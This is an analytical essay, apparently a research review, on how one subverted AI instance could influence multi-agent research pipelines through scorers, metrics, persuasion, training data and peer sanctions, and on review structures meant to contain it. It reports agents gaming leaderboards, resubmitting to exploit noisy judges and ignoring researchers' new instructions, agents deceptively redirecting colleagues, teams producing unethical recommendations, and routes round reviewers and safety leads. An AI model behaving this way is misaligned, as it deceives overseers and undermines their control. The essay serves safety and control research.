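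In the later study, Chen and colleagues compared their agents with 28 experienced researchers, who proposed 30 ideas for fixing seven alignment failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while each score reported for the agents was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The result is better evidence of how many ideas the agents could test than of how good a typical one was.

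The two studies give mixed evidence on how much influence comes from choosing the starting question. Wen and colleagues' agents did much better when each had a different starting direction, and without one they soon settled on similar ideas. An instance that assigned those directions could therefore help or hinder the whole team. In Chen and colleagues' study, however, starting from a human researcher's idea made no difference to the final scores. With a clear metric and time to try hundreds of methods, the agents could apparently recover from a mediocre start.

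### The power of the metric

Agents in both studies tried to raise their scores in ways the researchers hadn't intended. On Wen and colleagues' mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct. It told the strong model to choose that answer, bypassing the weak teacher. Other agents trained the same method with many random settings and kept the version that happened to score highest, or worked out some of the hidden answers from their scores.

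None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was extremely tight, around ten in hundreds of hours of research. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified the cheating entries.

Chen and colleagues kept one test entirely out of the agents' reach and had a monitor approve each program before it ran. Each agent also had to describe its method before seeing the result, so it couldn't invent a justification afterward. Only one of the 39 cheating attempts they confirmed reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none was among the methods they reported.

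No agent in either study could change the scorer. An instance that maintained the scorer wouldn't need to outwit it, and could make its preferred methods look good no matter who had proposed them. The other agents would then improve those methods in good faith. (A cheat on a shared forum can also spread by example, as Vaid found.)

When AI models do the scoring, the agent that writes the graders' instructions may have more influence than any single grader. A laboratory might start a fresh instance to grade each answer, in which case one bad grader would affect only one score, while the agent that wrote the instructions would affect them all.

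Three runs by another research group show how strongly a metric can influence a team. In each run, four to six Claude agents submitted findings to a leaderboard, read one another's submissions and received scores from a hidden test. The researchers sometimes copied an agent's conversation and asked the copy what it was trying to do. Another model then rated how well the agent's stated goal and behavior matched the researchers' intentions.

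In the first run, the agents had to teach a model some invented concepts. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. But the questioning revealed that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor, and another had made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row because it thought the scores were mostly noise.

In the second run, the agents had to give a model a hidden behavior that would survive further training. They reached the top of the scale almost at once, so the metric stopped being useful. They then designed their own harder tests and used them to find a method that worked. The researchers considered this by far the most successful of the three runs, and think the agents followed the spirit of the task because they could no longer raise the score. But agents that write their own tests also decide what counts as success, so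 a subverted instance among them could gain much of the scorer's influence without being assigned that role.

In the third run, the agents had to write a blog post arguing for a fixed conclusion, and AI judges scored it. The post had barely changed after about 150 submissions. The agents had decided that the judges' scores varied by chance, so they kept resubmitting the same text to try to get a higher score. When the researchers intervened and asked for good science, the agents prioritized their original instruction to maximize the score. The one-sided task may have encouraged them to treat misrepresentation as acceptable.

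When the researchers repeated the second and third runs with a different number of agents, and in one case a different model, the agents behaved in much the same way. Replacing one experimenter would probably have changed little. The metric seems to have mattered more than which agents were working, and in the third run it mattered more than new instructions from people. The evidence is thin, since there were only three tasks and the agents could have lied when questioned.

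These runs also suggest how the write-up stage could become influential. The agents' descriptions of their work grew harder to understand over the hours, and each run produced a couple of hundred submissions. A manager who can't follow the originals will probably depend on an AI summary, and the researchers worry that someone who already has an idea of how a run went will ask the AI to look for what they expect to find. A subverted summarizer could then mislead the manager just by confirming that expectation.

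### Redirecting a colleague's research

An instance that controls neither the data nor the scorer can still try to change what its colleagues work on. It has some opportunity to do so, because automated researchers do seem to use each other's posts. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum from their sycophancy experiment, the agents' best method closed 17% of the gap to a perfect safety score instead of 23%. (They ran each version only once, so the difference could be chance.)

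Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested this kind of redirection in a simplified copy of Wen and colleagues' pipeline, with two agents instead of nine. One agent had hidden instructions to draw the other away from its assigned line of research without making up facts. It could influence the other agent only by posting findings to the forum. In the comparison runs, an ordinary agent with no such aim took its place, so the experiment measures influence directly.

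After up to 16 alternating work sessions, another model read the colleague's records and rated how far its research had moved toward the influencer's preferred direction, from 0 (no movement) to 1 (complete adoption). Smith and colleagues counted ratings of 0.5 or higher as a change of direction. Persuasion raised the rate of such changes by an average of 21 percentage points across 23 pairings of models. When both agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the increase was over 62 points.

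The influencer's model made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.1 Fast were very effective against most of their targets, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had little or no measurable effect. Twelve of the 23 pairings showed a statistically clear increase, and none showed a clear decrease.

Longer contact may increase the effect. In a small trial with one pairing, the colleague changed direction in 3 of 15 runs (20%) with 8 sessions, 64% of runs with 16 sessions, and all three runs with 64 sessions, though three runs are too few to give a reliable rate. Automated researchers in a real laboratory might share a forum for much longer.

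The size of the effect depends on a rather uncertain measure. The rating came from GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly old model, and people checked the study's other AI graders but not this one. A cutoff also magnifies small changes, since a rise from 0.45 to 0.55 turns a failure into a success.

A change of direction isn't necessarily harmful, either. Smith and colleagues used three target directions and labeled one of them, evolutionary search, a dead end. Evolutionary search makes random changes to a model and keeps the ones that help. But in the original experiment by Wen and colleagues, a method that combined a similar search with other techniques scored 0.93, so an agent that followed its colleague into evolutionary search might have done well.

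The scoring tool also returned stored results, because Smith and colleagues were studying persuasion rather than the methods. In a working pipeline, fresh results could show the redirected agent that its new approach was failing, and the agent might abandon it. In a team of nine, more agents would compete for each agent's attention. As in most of the persuasion experiments, the influencers were following instructions, and some received advice on how to persuade.

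In the worked example, a 21-point increase in the chance of redirecting one experimenter would affect only about 0.1% of later work. The same persuasive ability could have far more influence if used on an agent that designs the metric, though the experiment didn't include such an agent.

Persuasion was less useful when the two agents wanted different things. In another of the study's settings, they negotiated a meeting time for their users. An agent told to persuade got its preferred time in 36% of runs, compared with 3% in fair negotiations. But 35% of its negotiations ended with no meeting at all, so on average it did no better than an agent that negotiated fairly. Agents that used deception got their preferred time in 70% of runs, and fewer of their negotiations ended without a meeting. In the settings where one agent reviewed another's requests, every model that Smith and colleagues tested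 could turn some rejections into approvals.

### Influence that outlasts the instance

An instance can have influence after its session ends if it helps choose or write the training data for a new model. Its choices can affect the new model's weights, which every instance of that model shares.

Chen and colleagues have tried a small version of this. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early, partly trained version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an audit of ten alignment failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

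This experiment measured only those ten failures, but it suggests that an AI system could have a large effect on a stronger model's behavior with very little data. At one minute per example, a person could read all 2,400 examples in 40 hours, so human review is a realistic safeguard against openly harmful material.

Someone who reads training data might not notice everything a model will learn from it. For example, one model passed on its preference for owls to another through sequences of numbers, an effect that Cloud and colleagues named subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains that the first model may have the trait only because of its instructions, such as a line telling it that it is obsessed with cats.

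This matters for a single subverted instance because an operator could remove the cat obsession from the first model by ending the session, but after training, every copy of the second model has it in its weights.

The effect is real but may be narrower than it first appeared. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small Qwen model. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in a small Gemma model. But *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that uses less computing power because it adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, a laboratory that adjusts all of a model's weights has less reason to worry. The explanation is hard to test on the GPT models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its customers' training jobs work.

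A laboratory's training data would normally come from many sources, which should dilute what any one instance contributes. The examples in Chen and colleagues' experiment came from simple templates and public datasets, so they contained less free-form model writing that could carry a hidden trait. Sonnet 5's most obvious influence was over which examples to include.

Agents might also influence training by how they treat each other. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that earned a reward. In *Social Sanction Gaming gives Multi-Agent AIs Powerful Control over their Reinforcement*, Khoriaty and Riché (2026) propose that agents training together could help peers whose behavior they like and hinder peers whose behavior they dislike. The peers that received help would succeed more often, so training would strengthen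 the behavior the other agents liked.

Suppose cautious and careless agents both succeed at half of their tasks. If a teammate withholds help from the cautious agents and their success rate falls to 40%, the careless agents earn rewards 25% more often. Training would gradually favor carelessness, even though the people who set the rewards had no such preference.

Khoriaty and Riché describe their proposal as speculative, and nobody has shown a language model doing this deliberately. But some research on how artificial agents learn social norms already uses the basic mechanism, with peers' public disapproval serving as a punishment that the agents learn from. Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* describes algorithms for games in which an agent accounts for how its behavior will change what the other players learn. Such algorithms often produce cooperation,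 so influence over another agent's training can be beneficial.

One instance could probably achieve little this way by itself. If it took part in one training session out of 10,000, the help it gave or withheld would hardly change the average. The effect could be large if many copies had the same preference, but the problem would then no longer be a single misaligned instance.

The proposal is still worth testing because training might do little to discourage an agent from hindering a colleague. Training tends to discourage an agent from deliberately failing its own tasks, since it loses the reward. But if each agent is rewarded separately, hindering a colleague may barely affect its own reward. If the whole team shares one reward, an agent that makes a colleague fail also lowers its own reward, so training can discourage this too.

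## Which organizational structures contain one bad instance?

A research pipeline needs some influential positions, such as the scorer's. But its designers can decide how many other agents must agree before an instance in one of those positions can change anything. Economists worked out the basic trade-off for human organizations in the 1980s.

### One approval or all of them

Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two ways of arranging two reviewers who sometimes make honest mistakes. In what they call a hierarchy, the first reviewer passes the projects it approves to the second, and a project goes ahead only if both approve it. In a polyarchy, a project that one reviewer rejects goes to the other, and it goes ahead if either approves it. If each reviewer has a chance p of approving a given project, and the two judge independently, the project's chances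 are

hierarchy: p²

polyarchy: 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p²

The polyarchy's approval rate is 2p(1 − p) higher than the hierarchy's for both good and bad projects, so it accepts more bad projects but rejects fewer good ones.

For example, suppose two reviewers each independently approve 90% of good code changes and 10% of bad ones. If both must approve, 81% of good changes and 1% of bad ones go through. If either can approve, the figures are 99% and 19%. Accepting a single approval raises both rates by 18 percentage points, so the choice depends on how common bad changes are and how much harm they do. If nine changes in ten are good, requiring both approvals is better only when the harm from a bad change is more than nine times the benefit of a good one. A minor bug probably doesn't do that much harm, but a change that disables a monitor easily could, so a laboratory has good reason to apply different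 rules to these two kinds of change.

These reviewers are all honest. The table below adds a third reviewer with the same error rates, then replaces one of the three with a subverted instance that always approves bad changes or always rejects good ones.

| Rule | Bad changes approved, all sound | Bad changes approved, one subverted | Good changes rejected, all sound | Good changes rejected, one subverted |
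|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 1% | 27.1% | 100% |
| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 19% | 2.8% | 19% |
| Any one can approve | 27.1% | 100% | 0.1% | 1% |

Unanimity protects best against an instance trying to get a bad change approved, since its vote raises the approval rate by less than one percentage point. But the same rule lets it block every good change, including security fixes. If the reviewers work in sequence, the first can block changes unnoticed, because the others never see what it rejects. A majority rule limits both kinds of damage but doesn't fully prevent either. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz worked out the best committee size and level of consensus, given the cost of extra reviews.

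The table shows only the effect of the subverted reviewer's vote. If that reviewer's arguments also raise each colleague's chance of approving a bad change from 10% to 30%, even a rule requiring unanimous approval lets through 9% of bad changes instead of 1%.

### Reviewers that miss the same faults

All these figures depend on the assumption that reviewers make mistakes independently. If three reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their misses are unrelated, all three will miss a given fault 0.1% of the time.

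Now suppose that 5% of faults are invisible to all three, perhaps because they run on the same model, and that each reviewer still misses 10% overall. Each then misses about 5.3% of the visible faults, and the chance that all three miss a given fault is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

That is about 501 faults in 10,000, or 50 times as many, although each reviewer's own record looks the same as before. Adding reviewers of the same kind can't bring the number below 500.

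An operator could detect the shared blind spot by planting known faults and checking how many of those missed by one reviewer are also missed by a second. The second reviewer would miss 10% of them if the misses were independent, but misses about 53% with the shared blind spot.

A subverted instance makes matters worse because it can choose which faults to introduce. If it knows what its reviewers overlook, which is more likely when it runs on the same model as they do, it can keep to the 5% of faults that they all miss, and three reviewers then protect the organization no better than none. Mixing models should reduce the overlap in what reviewers miss, though it adds complications. A check that doesn't involve a language model, such as running the finished program on fresh data, may reduce it further.

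### When agents leave safety to each other

The arithmetic also assumes that each reviewer's effort is fixed. Sah and Stiglitz note that an organization's structure affects which mistakes its members make, as well as how those mistakes combine. In the AI organizations that Shen and colleagues built, for example, members overlooked problems that the same model noticed when it worked alone.

These organizations were less aligned than single agents but more effective. On the consulting tasks with Claude Opus 4.1, they scored 0.55 higher on business goals, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one task, a bank wanted more profit from customers, many of them poor, who often refinanced their loans. A single agent refused to target them and suggested fairer products. An organization proposed targeting poor neighborhoods, and when its own members raised ethical concerns, it recommended paperwork to help the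 bank defend the practice. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also found the organizations' work less ethical.

Shen and colleagues trace much of the gap to how managers divided the work. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow ones, such as financial projections, mostly didn't consider ethics. These specialists ignored the objectors' emails and then left the objectors off later messages. Sound colleagues may therefore fail to stop a subverted one, because their objections help only if someone acts on them.

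Peer approval didn't fix the problem either. In a task to build a news recommender, one agent devised a test that rewarded misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced method itself but approved the test without comment. In another run, one agent wrote documentation promising to limit misinformation while another wrote code that ranked the most misleading articles first. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent.

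Shen and colleagues tested 90 consultancies that varied in size, hierarchy and who could email whom, and none of these features had much effect on the ethics gap. Using a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, helped more. The gap almost disappeared on the consulting tasks and on a medical task, but stayed the same on the news task.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for structures that would close the gap. In their medical task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between them. The ordinary team had a project manager and eight coders who could not message each other.

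The gap between the team and the single agent varied by model and task. With Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's, while with Sonnet 4.6 the difference was about 1 point. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five Claude models tested. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent or from the team's behavior on a different task.

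Ordinary review didn't reliably help, whether each coder had its own reviewer, the coders reviewed each other, or the manager reviewed everything. Three other changes made no reliable difference either: telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system, making every coder responsible for safety, and having coders report concerns to the manager. A group chat helped in some cases.

In the most reliable arrangement, the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work and named one coder as safety lead, with authority to edit any file. The table shows how many points each change added to the ordinary team's safety score (out of 100) across all five models.

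| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The lead and the specification together did better than a single agent on the sepsis task and recovered about two thirds of the gap on the news task. The lead alone barely helped on the news task. On the consulting tasks with Opus 4.1, an ethics lead outside the chain of command was enough to beat the single agent. However, these scores partly measure caution, because a program that treated every patient would get a perfect safety score and a terrible business score.

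Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member does less about a problem because someone else could deal with it. They had a model check the transcripts for three behaviors: whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often. Adjusting for the three behaviors removed 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the news task. The researchers observed these behaviors rather than assigning them, so even the 84% doesn't prove the cause.

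Every agent in these teams was cooperative. The main comparisons by Shen and colleagues had no subverted member either. In a side test, they told some agents to ignore ethics, and even a few such agents lowered a consultancy's ethics score, but the test did not isolate the effect of a single agent. Both studies are therefore evidence about neglect, and a structure that corrects neglect may not withstand an attack. Research on AI control makes the more pessimistic assumption that some agents may work against their operators.

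### The safety lead as a target

A safety lead that can edit every file to fix problems can also use that access to add a flaw. In Srinivasan and colleagues' teams, an ordinary coder was responsible for one of the program's eight parts, while the lead had authority over all eight. The lead's teammates would also have reason to accept a strange change from it as a safety fix. *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a malicious agent high in a hierarchy could do much damage, and suggests that an AI at the top may need a person or a rule-based checker above it.

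The lead may still be worth having. If a team without one scores 60 out of 100 on safety, a team with a sound lead scores 86, and a team with a subverted lead scores 0, then having a lead raises the average score as long as the chance that the lead is subverted is below about 30%. This comparison favors the team without a lead, because it assumes that none of the coders is subverted. But the average is the wrong measure when one failure could be irreversible. A laboratory might accept a 1% chance of a ruined experiment in return for better work the rest of the time, but refuse the same chance of corrupting its next model.

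The risk grows if the lead also chooses other agents. In *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (1986), Sah and Stiglitz found that the quality of managers varies more over time when the authority to appoint them is more centralized. A good appointer does a lot of good in such a system, but by the same logic, a subverted lead that assigned roles or briefed its successor could keep its influence after an operator replaced it.

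One response is to let the lead stop a release but not edit anything. The lead could then delay the work, but another agent would have to write the flaw. This protection is weaker if the lead can also send work back with instructions. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, had teams of five agents write market reports about 43 laptops. Each laptop got one report from a team whose manager could order up to two revisions and one from a team whose manager could only comment. Reports from the teams whose manager could order revisions contained 53% more hedging words such as "may" and "could", even though the manager had no way to punish an agent that ignored an order. The extra words seem to have been added during revision.

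Teams whose manager could order revisions wrote reports that scored slightly lower for usefulness (4.62 out of 5, compared with 4.72), and they used about 50% more tokens. Agachan and colleagues conclude that authority helps when the manager can verify the work and hurts when the manager can only give opinions. Their data support the second claim better than the first, because the only facts they could check, the laptops' specifications, were nearly always right in both kinds of team. Still, the conclusion fits the sepsis task, where a safety lead could run the program and count the missed patients.

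### Who can act alone?

Separation of duties is the rule that no member can complete a sensitive action alone. An organization chart doesn't show whether an AI team follows this rule. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) checked three coding agents in 13 configurations against a list of 599 sensitive outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project. For each outcome, it identified the smallest group of participants, human or AI, that could bring it about.

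OpenAI's Codex could achieve almost the same outcomes in its most permissive setting (599) as in its more cautious ones (597). But the cautious settings required a second participant's approval for 279 of the 597, so the agent could achieve only 53% of them alone, compared with 100% in the permissive setting. In another product, OpenCode, a mode intended for planning allowed exactly the same outcomes as the mode for building, and a single participant could achieve all of them.

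Adding agents doesn't necessarily separate duties. When Codex starts a helper agent, the helper has the same authority as its parent, so the organization now has one more agent that could subvert it by acting alone.

Adding a second participant can be fairly easy. In the least restrictive mode of Google's Gemini CLI, switching on an AI reviewer raised the average number of participants needed from 1.01 to 1.99 without changing what the system as a whole could do. However, this measure counts a reviewer as a barrier even if the first agent could easily persuade it.

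Software can enforce some of these divisions, so that they don't depend on agents following instructions. In *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, an agent can grant permissions to agents it has started but never to itself. In one design it supports, the builder can't run what it has built, and the runner can't change what it receives. Approval applies to one exact version of a file, so an agent can't get a harmless version approved and then run a different one. To get a flawed version run, the builder would have to convince an approver that the version is safe, which these restrictions don't prevent.

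### Paired leads and rotation

The same logic supports appointing two safety leads and requiring both to agree before either edits another agent's work. If each has an independent 1% chance of being subverted, the chance that a subverted lead can act without having to fool anyone falls from 1% to 0.01%, but the chance that a subverted lead can block necessary fixes rises to about 2%. Adding a third lead and deciding by majority would prevent any one lead from blocking everything, but would require running another agent.

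Two leads may share blind spots if they run on the same model, and may persuade each other if they talk constantly. Warnings and adversarial training might make the aligned lead harder to mislead, but the experiments on those defenses didn't involve an agent with a lead's authority.

Rotation, in which a fresh instance takes over as lead at regular intervals, helps most against faults that develop while an instance is serving as lead. Suppose a lead has a 1% chance each day of reading something that subverts it, and that a subverted lead stays subverted. If one lead serves for 30 days, the team can expect to spend about 4.2 of those days under a subverted lead. With a new lead every day, the figure is 0.3 days.

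Rotation helps much less if instances are already subverted when they arrive. If each new instance has a 1% chance of being subverted on arrival, keeping one lead for 30 days and using a new lead each day both average 0.3 bad days. But the chance of at least one bad day is 1% with a single lead and 26% with 30. So rotation could increase the risk where a single bad approval is enough to cause disaster. It is more attractive where influence builds up slowly, as it seemed to when Smith and colleagues gave one agent more sessions to redirect its colleague's research. Each new lead also needs handover notes, which a subverted lead might write.

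### What each agent can see

Structures also differ in how information reaches the agent that decides, and two experiments on this seem to contradict each other. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), faulty agents lowered accuracy by 5.5 points in hierarchical teams, 10.5 in flat teams and 23.7 in linear teams. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) tested faults in the messages between agents and found that flat teams succeeded 53% of the time, compared with about 3% for hierarchical and linear teams.

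The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because in both, the better structure gave the deciding agent information by more than one route. The older study attributes the hierarchy's resilience to a senior agent that saw several agents' answers to the same question. In the newer study, the flat team had a second, direct route for the evidence, while the hierarchy had only one. The number of separate routes may therefore matter more than whether the team has a boss.

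Extra routes may do little against a subverted instance that works quietly. In the part of the newer study that tracked detection, 32% of the flat teams' runs failed, compared with about 95% for the other two structures. But about half of the flat teams' failures were silent, compared with fewer than a fifth of the others', so all three structures had silent failures in about 17% of runs. The flat teams' overall failure rate was lower because they had fewer noticeable failures.

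Giving agents less information can also help. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a document-writing system in which a Composer drafts the text, a Corroborator checks it against the sources, and a Critic judges the argument without seeing the sources. The Critic has no tool for opening the source files, so it can't read them even if another agent persuades it to try. Instructions planted in a source could reach the Critic only if they survived into the draft.

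Across 474 writing tasks, the Corroborator flagged 52% of the 733 documents it checked as containing at least one unsupported claim. In the 98 projects with full scores, the Critic's rating rose by an average of 25 points out of 100 between the first draft and the last. One task asked for a literature review from a file that held only search results. The Composer invented themes in the first draft, and the Corroborator rejected it. By the fourth draft, the Composer said it would not invent anything and offered alternatives, and the Critic gave that draft 85 out of 100.

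This is an encouraging demonstration, but weak evidence that the separation caused the improvement. Waites did not compare the system with a single agent, or with agents that had the same roles and full access to the sources. All the agents ran on Claude 4.5 models, a person supervised the work throughout, and the system drafted the paper about itself. The paper argues that the nearly even split between flagged and accepted documents indicates genuine quality control, but a checker that tossed a coin would produce the same split. The rise in scores is also hard to interpret, because the Composer revised its drafts using feedback from the agent that scored them.

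Waites also didn't test a subverted agent. The Critic can't see the sources, which protects it from misleading ones but also keeps it from catching false claims that the Corroborator passes. This makes the Corroborator a single point of subversion for facts, though a second Corroborator that worked separately would reduce the risk. Separating information can also lead honest groups to wrong decisions. In Anthropic's test, each decisive fact was known to only one of four agents, and with most models, the group chose wrongly.

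An organization also needs to control shared memory, because a compromise can spread through it. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey, concludes that network structure, routing rules and shared memory determine how fast a compromise spreads and how hard it is to contain. Damage is much harder to undo once it has reached shared memory, so a laboratory might let agents read a common file freely but require a second agent's approval to change it.

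### Human sign-off

A person who approves the most sensitive actions is the participant least likely to share a model's blind spots. L3M reserves some approvals for people, and many coding agents can be set to do the same. Chen, Jing and colleagues found that Gemini CLI's default mode required a person to confirm 473 of the 552 outcomes the system could achieve. An intermediate mode required confirmation for 382, and the least restrictive mode required it for 7.

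Requiring more human approvals doesn't necessarily give people more control. Someone who received 400 requests in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each and would have to rely on an AI summary of any complicated change. With ten requests a day, the same person would have 48 minutes for each and could run a test or ask a second agent that hadn't seen the requesting agent's argument.

This favors requiring human approval only for a short list of actions that are hard to reverse or that affect everything downstream. The list should include changing the scorer, adding to the training data, widening an agent's permissions and appointing a safety lead. Changes to the list also need human approval, because an instance that could remove an action from it could then take that action without having to persuade anyone.
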